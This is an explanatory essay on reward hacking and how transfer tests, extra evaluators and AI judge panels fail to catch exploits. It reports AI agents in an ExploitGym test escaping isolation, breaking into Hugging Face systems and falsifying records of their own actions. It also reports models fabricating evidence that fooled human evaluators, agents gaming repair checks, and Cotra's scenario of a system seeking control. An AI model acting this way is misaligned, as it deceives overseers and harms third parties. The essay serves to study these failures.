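| A movement rule that lets simulated agents ride on boxes | No | Yes, among simulators that share the rule | In all of those simulators, but not in a real room |
| Radio signals from the computers in one laboratory | Yes | No | Near computers that emit similar signals |
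| The behaviour of logic gates within the chip maker's limits | Yes | Yes | On any sound chip of that model |

Testers therefore have to choose the second setting carefully, because box-riding would pass a transfer test between two simulators that share the movement rule. The radio is harder to classify. It isn't an artifact exploit, because its signals are real, but it counts as a real-affordance exploit only if the circuit will be used near similar computers. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is hard to classify for the same reason, since the trick may have depended on one camera angle.

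A small calculation shows how the second question determines the result of a transfer test. Suppose a strategy scores $s_1$ wherever its feature is present and $s_0$ wherever it is absent, and that the feature is present in a share $p$ of the new settings. The average score in the new settings is $p s_1 + (1-p)s_0$, so the average fall is

$$B = (1-p)(s_1 - s_0).$$

If $p$ is 0, the whole advantage disappears, and if $p$ is 0.9, only a tenth of it does. $B$ does not depend on whether the feature is a radio wave or a line of code. The value of $p$ depends on where people use the system and can change over time. For Thompson's circuit, $p$ would be close to 1 if the chip always stayed on the same bench at around 31 °C, and much lower if it went into a car. Real features are often more common than simulator bugs, since many physical laws hold everywhere, but a circuit also relies on particular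 capacitances and signals.

### Evolving on several chips at once

If circuits come to depend on their surroundings because those surroundings never change, varying the surroundings during evolution should reduce that dependence. Thompson had proposed this in 1996. He planned to take about ten FPGAs from different production batches, hold them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score each circuit on how well it worked on all of them. He expected that circuits could evolve to work across a range of conditions, but warned that no experiment could cover every combination.

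*On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) describes an attempt to evolve a more robust circuit. Thompson took the final population from the tone experiment and let it evolve further on five chips, using an apparatus that Whitley and colleagues call the "Evolvatron". He kept the chips at the limits of the conditions that the circuit was supposed to tolerate, including temperature, power supply, packaging, nearby electronics and the circuit's position on the chip. Robustness evolved in four cases out of five. The sample is small, but it suggests that the original circuit's sensitivity was not an unavoidable result of using the chip's physics.

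The procedure resembles Jakobi's randomised simulations, except that the variation between Thompson's chips was real. A circuit that relied on the capacitance of one chip would score well on that chip and badly on the others, so selection favoured circuits that used only what the chips had in common.

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell again evolved a tone detector under a range of conditions, but they also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. A simulation that treated the chip as ordinary digital logic reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, whereas no simulation had ever reproduced that of the original tone detector. The set-up didn't require a digital design, and the circuits could still have used stray capacitance. However, this experiment differed from the 1996 one in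 both the clock and the varied conditions, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the change. The 1998 experiment is better evidence that varied conditions help without a clock.

Digital behaviour is a good thing for a circuit to rely on because manufacturers guarantee that every gate will settle to the correct 0 or 1 within stated limits of temperature and voltage, even though transistors differ slightly between chips and behave differently when warm. The fragile tone detector and the robust one both ran on real transistors, so being physical doesn't explain the difference. The robust one was robust because it relied on behaviour that stayed the same across chips and temperatures.

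The same reasoning applies to strategies that the designers would reject. Testing Layzell's radio on five boards in five buildings would not have exposed it if a similar computer had been running beside each board.

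## Why exploits of common and stable features pass the test

Switching off the nearby computers would have stopped Layzell's radio but not an ordinary oscillator. An exploit that relies on human trust is harder to expose this way. It keeps its score unless the tester removes the trust, and then honest strategies lose their scores too.

A hypothetical assistant answers 100 questions and earns a point for each answer the user approves. An honest version answers 80 correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 20, which earns nothing. A bluffing version gives the same 80 correct answers and makes up plausible ones for the rest. Users who accept answers without checking them give the honest version 80 points and the bluffing version 100. The tester can change the topic, the language, the screen layout and the users, but if the new users are equally trusting, the scores stay at 80 and 100.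 A transfer test can reveal dependence only on the things it varies, so this one, which keeps trust constant, can't show that the bluffing version's extra 20 points depend on it.

Suppose the tester then brings in users who reject half of all answers at random. The honest version drops from 80 points to 40 and the bluffing version from 100 to 50, because correct answers also earn nothing when users reject them. If users reject a share $d$ of answers at random, a score of $s$ becomes $(1-d)s$, so every strategy loses the same fraction. The bluffing version loses more points only because it started with more. The test also no longer resembles real use, since nobody would deploy an assistant among people who ignore half of what it tells them.

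One change that does separate the two versions is having the new users look up every answer in a reliable source. The bluffer then falls to 80, and the honest version stays where it was. But this requires the ground truth for every answer, and a developer who could get that could have used it to score the assistant in the first place.

### What survives a good test

Transfer tests are still worth running, as another invented example shows. Suppose training produces 100 high-scoring strategies, of which 60 are honest, 25 are artifact exploits and 15 are real-affordance exploits that use common and stable features. A transfer test rejects 90% of the artifact exploits and 5% of the other strategies, because any strategy can happen to do badly in a new setting. The fractions in the table are averages over many such pools.

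| Kind of strategy | Before the test | Share rejected | After the test | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 5% | 57 | 77.3% |
| Artifact exploit | 25 | 90% | 2.5 | 3.4% |
| Real-affordance exploit | 15 | 5% | 14.25 | 19.3% |
| All | 100 | | 73.75 | 100% |

Exploits fall from 40% of the pool to about 23%, which is an improvement. But real-affordance exploits rise from 15% of the pool to about 19%, and from 37.5% of all exploits to about 85%, because their number has hardly changed while most of the other exploits have gone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate because their mechanisms differ. In this example, the pooled rate nearly halves, but it doesn't show that the remaining exploits are mostly of the kind the test cannot find.

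It would be wrong to say that passing such a test means nothing. The chance that a strategy is honest rises from 60% to 77% once it has passed. The test gives no signal in a narrower sense, which concerns only the choice between "honest" and "real-affordance exploit". Before the test, the odds were 60 to 15, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{real-affordance exploit}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{60}{15}\times\frac{0.95}{0.95} = 4.$$

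A failure also leaves the odds at 4 to 1, since the test rejects 3 honest strategies and 0.75 real-affordance exploits. Repeating the test in fresh settings doesn't help much either. A second round with the same rejection rates would reduce exploits to 20.3% of the pool, but further rounds could never reduce them below 20%, the share real-affordance exploits would have if every artifact exploit were gone.

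The 90% in this example is plausible. Thaman's four hardening measures cut exploits by 87.7% relative to the original harness, though they blocked exploits rather than detecting them, as the test in the example does. The 5% may be optimistic. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests to close loopholes in programming tasks, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct reference solution. A developer who used them unchecked would have discarded much honest work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a mistake.

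The argument depends most on the assumption that honest strategies and real-affordance exploits fail equally often. If the exploits needed a feature that some of the new settings lacked, the test might reject 30% of them, and the odds would improve to 57 to 10.5, or about 5.4 to 1. Honest strategies can also fail more often than exploits. An honest robotic grasp needs enough friction and a strong enough grip, whereas a fake grasp needs only a hand in front of a camera. If a change of objects led the test to reject 20% of honest strategies but still only 5% of the fakes, the odds would worsen to 48 to 14.25, or about 3.4 to 1, and passing the test would be slight evidence that a strategy was a fake.

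Testers can't make up for this by rejecting whatever looks strange. Go players at first suspected that AlphaGo's unconventional move was an operator's mistake. Dharna and colleagues observe that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits.

### When the test becomes part of training

So far the tester has only filtered strategies that already existed. Developers can also build the test into training, as Jakobi did by randomising the artificial parts of his simulation. Suppose they subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the brittleness signal $B$, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Since $B = S_{\text{training}} - S_{\text{changed}}$, the penalised score is

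$$S_{\text{training}} - \lambda B = (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{training}} + \lambda\,S_{\text{changed}}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores in the two settings. Penalising brittleness is therefore the same as training on a mixture of settings, and it adds no information about what the designers want.

An artifact exploit might score 100 in training and 10 after the change, while a real-affordance exploit scores 90 in both settings and an honest strategy scores 80 in both. With no penalty, the artifact exploit wins. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its score drops to 55 and the real-affordance exploit wins with 90. The honest strategy doesn't come first at any value of $\lambda$.

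Training can also increase the number of real-affordance exploits, which a filter cannot do. Suppose the developers refill the pool after each round by copying the survivors, and a real-affordance exploit gets 10% more copies than an honest strategy because it scores slightly higher. If honest strategies outnumber these exploits 4 to 1 at the start, they are in the minority after 15 rounds, because $1.1^{15}$ is about 4.2. The strategies don't need to understand anything for this to happen, just as Layzell's circuits didn't when selection favoured the ones that picked up a radio signal.

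Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, considers what happens when the system does understand its training. In her scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a very capable system called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human ratings and automatic scores. The raters make systematic errors, so some dishonest behaviour scores higher than honest behaviour. Magma finds some of these cases and corrects the rewards. Cotra expects such corrections to remove the bad behaviour that Magma can recognise and test for, but argues that they would "change the nature of the game Alex plays" and leave in place the strategy of doing whatever scores best.

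Her *Appendices* examine several such corrections, including the use of better-informed judges. Alex might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders rate its honesty, then talk to sixth-graders while ninth-graders rate it, and so on, in the hope that it learns to always expect a judge who knows more than its listener. But the series has to stop at the best judges Magma can find. Alex can then act as if those people were judging everything, and still be rewarded for anything they fail to catch.

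Another correction is to vary the judges, which comes closest to a transfer test. If some are conservative and others liberal, pandering to either side becomes risky, and Cotra accepts that a system unsure of its audience may manipulate people less. However, she expects some tactics, such as flattery, to be "fairly universal", and these would survive the change of judges as the 14.25 exploits did in the example above. She also thinks variety could make matters worse, because when every task has its own twist, a system may do better by working out how to score in each one than by following a simple habit of honesty.

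Magma could also punish bad behaviour after discovering it. Cotra thinks this would teach Alex to avoid only actions that people might later discover and punish. If Alex tried to seize control too early and Magma penalised the attempt, Alex would probably become more patient.

Cotra presents all this as a conditional argument, and says she is not confident even of that. She assumes that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce them, and that developers take only basic precautions. She also considers the objection that training might find honesty more easily than deception. Another objection is that a system might learn that cheating is bad while it is still too clumsy to cheat successfully, and keep that attitude, much as most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't. Cotra replies that neither tendency is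 likely to withstand a large and consistent difference in reward, though she allows that honesty might win if it earned almost as much as deception. Her argument therefore depends heavily on how often deception earns more reward and how much more it earns, which neither the scenario nor the arithmetic can settle.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems "routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks", such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. The paper also describes this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent". This is some evidence that training favours exploits, but much weaker evidence for the patient, long-term planner in Cotra's scenario.

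### Training in the place of use

A transfer test requires two settings, and some systems have only one. In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, Lambert regards the reality gap in robotics as a kind of protection, since it keeps some of the worst exploits from working on a physical machine. A system that learns from live users of a digital service has no such gap, which Lambert calls "sim=real". It is trained and used in the same setting, so $B$ is zero for every strategy, honest or not, and any exploit that training finds already works on real people.

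Lambert adds that digital systems get feedback much faster than robots. A robot has to wait for motors and limbs to move, while a program waits only for a server. Fast feedback lets the system try many more strategies, which is a separate problem from developers losing the warning that a gap would give them. The reward makes this worse because it is a single number, and training ignores any effect on users that the number leaves out.

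Lambert argues from general principles and doesn't measure an exploit in a live service. His equation is also only approximately true. Users change their habits, and a service may spread to countries where people respond differently, so a strategy that works now can fail later. Training on live users still prevents exploits of a simulator, because it doesn't use one.

The gap between a test and the real world can close by accident when language-model agents are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a code as proof. The agents worked on computers that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found weaknesses in a service that the test computers shared, used it to reach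 the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent six days on site and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records.

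The attack didn't benefit the agents. Most of them already had the right code because they had worked out how the test generated it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the code in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, but agrees that the attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the code.

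The shortcut to the code was an artifact exploit, since it worked only in ExploitGym. The break-in used weaknesses in real systems, but it earned no points, so it was a by-product of the search for an exploit. A comparison of scores would have missed it. The isolation was supposed to keep the agents' actions inside the test, and no measurement of performance could show that the isolation had failed.

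The incident also resembles Cotra's account of how corrections change a model's incentives. The agents believed there was a second check, so they tried to beat it, and some looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they assessed. OpenAI's staff closed one route to the internet in early July and rebuilt the shared service, but by 8 July agents had found another. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced these attempts.

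Although weaknesses in computer systems are common, whether a model uses them can depend a great deal on its instructions and on whether it has an honest way to succeed. The incident centred on tasks that might have had no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that it uses for the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

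### Whether these are the most dangerous exploits

An exploit can do lasting harm only if it works in real use. A robot whose only trick is surfing on boxes will stand still in a real room, and its makers will notice. This is a good reason to worry more about real-affordance exploits, but it concerns only how long the harm lasts. A strategy that fails only once can still do a great deal of damage.

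*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes both dangers. The first half is about a slow decline in which society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces, for example, might reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding their failures and putting pressure on those who complain. These exploits rely on citizens seeing only a small part of what the police do, which is true almost everywhere. Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving the measures and adding restrictions. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to correct by reasoning, and the corrections themselves come to rely on trial and error aimed at some other measurable goal.

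The second half describes sudden collapse. Some AI systems gain influence by being useful and appearing harmless, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures add to the disruption, which pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, and those fail too. Part of the collapse comes from systems that stop cooperating because they no longer gain by it, but part of it is ordinary brittleness. A strategy can pass every transfer test before deployment and still break in conditions nobody thought to test.

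Neither danger always outweighs the other. In an invented example, an exploit that does one unit of harm a day and goes unnoticed for three years does about 1,100 units of harm. A brittle control system that works well for three years and then causes an accident worth 2,000 units is worse. The accident is also more likely to be catastrophic if many copies of the system fail at once, which may happen if they all learned to rely on the same feature.

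Cotra argues that accidents caused by brittleness should become rarer, because better AI systems usually cope better with unfamiliar situations. In her scenario, however, Alex would be generalising well if it tried to take control, because it would be applying the skills it learned in training to the same aim of scoring highly. That risk would grow as Alex became more capable, even as its results on transfer tests improved. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones to warn them before a large one. In the example of the 100 strategies, the test removed 22.5 of the 25 exploits that were most likely to fail visibly, but fewer than one of the 15 that would have gone on working. The test still prevents real accidents, but developers who see few failures afterwards shouldn't take that as evidence that few exploits remain.

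Both essays are arguments about the future, and neither offers data on how often either kind of exploit does harm. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thought the most likely risk was a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. If he is right, blind spots will become more common and more stable, because fewer people will be able to notice errors.

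### Across places, over time and after disclosure

How much harm an exploit does depends on how long it keeps working. Saying that an exploit "works everywhere" can mean that it works for other users, tasks or machines at about the same time, that it keeps working as users gain experience and software changes, or that it still works on people who know about the trick. A transfer test measures robustness across users, tasks and machines. Measuring robustness over time requires repeating the test later, and measuring robustness after disclosure requires telling people how the exploit works and then trying it on them.

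Exploits can have one of these properties without the others. Volkswagen's software got the cars through a standard test that any laboratory could have run, but it was of little use once regulators knew about it. Layzell's radio, by contrast, depended on one laboratory's computers, but knowing about it does not weaken their signal, so it could have kept working there for as long as they stayed on. Disclosure matters only if someone can respond to it, in this case by changing how the program scored the circuits.

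*Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of how reliably agents repair computer systems, reports that some agents deliberately restored a service only temporarily because that was enough to pass the checks. The exploit might keep working even though the repair doesn't last, since it should pass any check that takes place soon after the repair. Checking again a week later would probably reveal the problem, but moving the same agent to another company's servers wouldn't.

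Disclosure can also stop a particular trick without stopping the behaviour behind it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff closed one route, but the agents kept looking and found another. A tester therefore needs to check both whether the old trick still works and whether the system has found a new one.

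Cotra's remark about flattery implies that it should work on most of the people who might act as judges. It could still lose its effect on people who have met it many times or who know that the system has learned to flatter them. Only experiments on people can show whether it does, and the answer may well differ from one blind spot to another.

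## Exploits of evaluators' blind spots

OpenAI gave no figures for the robot hand that fooled its evaluators, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of effect in language models. Both cases used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model stands in for human judges.

### Three rewards and two tasks

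Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is the ground truth, 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. People overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of confident or long answers, and a substitute modelled on their verdicts is likely to have the same faults. Wen and colleagues therefore expected that a model trained to exploit the substitute would also fool people, even though no person had judged its outputs during training.

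The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

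For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they studied how their evaluators worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

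Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, one to answer questions about a passage and the other to write programs. They then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, using 250 problems for each task. They hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. These evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same problem twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

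| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape the behaviour of language models, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model. The last column of the table compares the two versions only on problems that both got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing at random.

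Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers. The earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments often contradicted themselves. The trained version cited plausible statistics and argued consistently for one answer. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy for evaluators to find.

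Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible individuals don't explain the results. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and used the full three minutes on both versions' answers.

### An exploit that worked on people

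The experiment effectively tested whether the strategy transferred. The model learned it from a reward model or a pair of tests, and Wen and colleagues then had people judge the model's outputs. Subtracting human approval from a reward model's scores to calculate $B$ would be meaningless because the scores have no fixed scale, but approval can be compared before and after training. If the strategy had relied only on quirks of the reward model, approval would not have risen when people judged the outputs. It rose in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the training had worked.

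This is easy to understand in programming, since two easy tests and a hurried student's own tests check much the same things. The result for the general reward model is more surprising, because that model was trained on chatbot comparisons that anonymous website users made with their own prompts, yet the strategy learned from it worked on hired readers judging arguments about a passage. Wen and colleagues didn't tell the evaluators about the tricks, so the experiment tested whether the tricks worked on different people, but not whether they would keep working over time or after evaluators learned about them.

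In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained the models on the oracle reward itself and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The exploit had raised approval more, so approval was a poor measure of progress. On the questions, the model earned reward only for the right answer, so its arguments stayed weak and many evaluators said they were unsure. Approval of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make a model more misleading.

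Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the exploit with a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built one by comparing a model's activity when it affirmed that it was a helpful AI with its activity when it denied this. Those researchers tested the probe on a model that an overlapping team had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given a randomly chosen flawed program and a randomly chosen sound one, the probe rated the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues strengthened the probe and tried many settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

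They didn't establish why. Possibly the deliberately trained model had to detect its trigger and switch behaviour, which would leave a trace a probe could find. A model that has gradually shifted toward programs that pass easy tests may have no such switch. Whatever the cause, a detector's success on planted deception is weak evidence that it will catch deception that arises from a flawed reward.

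### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models had judged arguments about a passage without seeing it. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut each passage off after 482 tokens, so the model in training saw only the start. GPT-4o, asked to compare the full and shortened passages, judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. For most questions, the model could only guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

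The programming task had milder flaws. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper doesn't mention these limits. A table in one of its appendices does omit the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the table also omits it from the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of the passage, so readers would have had little reason to notice. Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information.

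Chandna and colleagues then repaired the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it ended at about 50% in the original experiment.

They also ran this new version on the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw what they call reward hacking, where the training reward rises while accuracy falls. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, in which they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The older model or the original instructions probably contributed too. A model can also become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance. Only a study with people could show whether that happened here, and Chandna and colleagues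 didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task.

Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. The two question-answering results are poor evidence for it, because few developers would knowingly hide the passage from the reward model. The programming result is better evidence, although its reward was a rule that Wen and colleagues had made as shallow as their evaluators' tests. The criticism affects the evidence about people less, because the evaluators had the passage and the trained model still fooled them more often than the earlier version did. The faults in the code help explain why the model learned this strategy, but not why it worked on people. Flawed training code can therefore lead a model to exploit a real weakness.

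### Adding more evaluators

One remedy is to have several evaluators check each output. If three evaluators each miss 20% of exploits, and their misses are independent, then 0.8% of exploits ($0.2^3$) get past all three. A fourth evaluator with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.16%.

Now suppose that 10% of exploits are invisible to everyone. Each evaluator still misses 20% in total, so the other half of its misses must come from the remaining 90% of exploits, of which it misses one in nine. The share that gets past all $n$ evaluators is

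$$0.1 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^n.$$

With three evaluators, 10.1% of exploits get past all of them, and adding more evaluators cannot bring that share below 10%. Almost 99% of the exploits that get past the first three are invisible to every evaluator, so a fourth would catch very few of them.

The same calculation applies to a transfer test that replaces one evaluator with another. If evaluators miss flaws independently, an exploit that fooled the first has a 20% chance of fooling the second, so a drop in score will usually expose it. If 10% of flaws are invisible to every evaluator, and each still misses 20% overall, the chance rises to 56%.

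### Reward models with the same habits

Whether a new evaluator restores the brittleness signal therefore depends on how many errors evaluators share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) investigated this with groups of reward models, called ensembles. A language model first learns from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples of its task (fine-tuning). Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which samples of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

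The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues then had one reward model choose the best of several outputs and the others score its choice. The others scored it lower, especially if they came from a different pretraining run. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Changing the evaluator did expose the inflated scores here, because part of each high score came from one reward model's own errors.

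Combining the scores of five reward models therefore helped. In one comparison, a reward model or an ensemble chose among several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 90% of the time for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% for single reward models. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model as the judge. It ranked the methods similarly, but its judgments showed more cases in which further training had made the outputs worse.

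They also found five exploits that the ensembles did not prevent:

- About half of an assistant's replies became lists, compared with 8% of the replies in the human preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

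The last two make sense as exploits because a short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. In each case, most members of the ensemble favoured the same change, so combining their scores did not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline cases, but that reinforcement learning pushes outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models can make the same mistake.

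Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people, but these experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to define the true reward. Any mistake the larger model shared with the smaller ones would have counted as correct, which may partly explain the better results.

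### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Reward models that differ only in their seeds can be expected to share some errors. Developers now also use language models from different companies as judges, but these may share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Twenty models that rated how well CVs matched job descriptions also shared errors.

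Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. Even after they allowed for these factors, more accurate models shared more of their errors. When one model grades another against its own answers, it marks any mistake they share as correct. In their tests, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, sometimes by a large margin for models from its own company.

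More recent measurements cover current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models decide which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. They convert the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five smaller open models with two sets of instructions each. The correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$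 approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation among leading models barely changed after adjusting for how difficult the smaller models found each pair of responses. Leading and smaller models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the amount of separate evidence the panel provided from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed panel of eleven was right by majority vote in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

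An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that shares a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that the main panel's majority was wrong in 319 cases, and that removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right in 104 of them.

Judges built in a different way may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with two decision models, which are a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, and using more capable models from each supplier did not change this. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top marks. Some apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

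### What a correlation leaves open

The evaluators in the invented example can be put on the same scale. Any two of them both miss one exploit in nine, so the correlation between their misses is

$$\rho = \frac{1/9 - 0.2^2}{0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.44,$$

which happens to equal the average that Hossain and colleagues found among their six leading models. This doesn't mean that 10% of real exploits are invisible to all such judges, because other patterns of error give the same correlation.

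For instance, every exploit might be detectable, but some might be much harder to spot than others. Let each exploit have its own chance $q$ of getting past any one evaluator, and let the share of exploits with $q$ below $x$ be $x^{1/4}$. One evaluator still misses 20% of exploits, and the correlation between two evaluators is still 0.44, but the share that all $n$ miss is now $1/(1+4n)$.

| Number of evaluators | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if 10% are invisible | All miss, if exploits vary in difficulty |
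|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

The last two patterns differ only when there are three or more evaluators. In the last one, adding evaluators keeps helping, but far more slowly than if their misses were independent. To tell the two patterns apart, a tester would need a large panel and the ground truth about exploits that every member missed.

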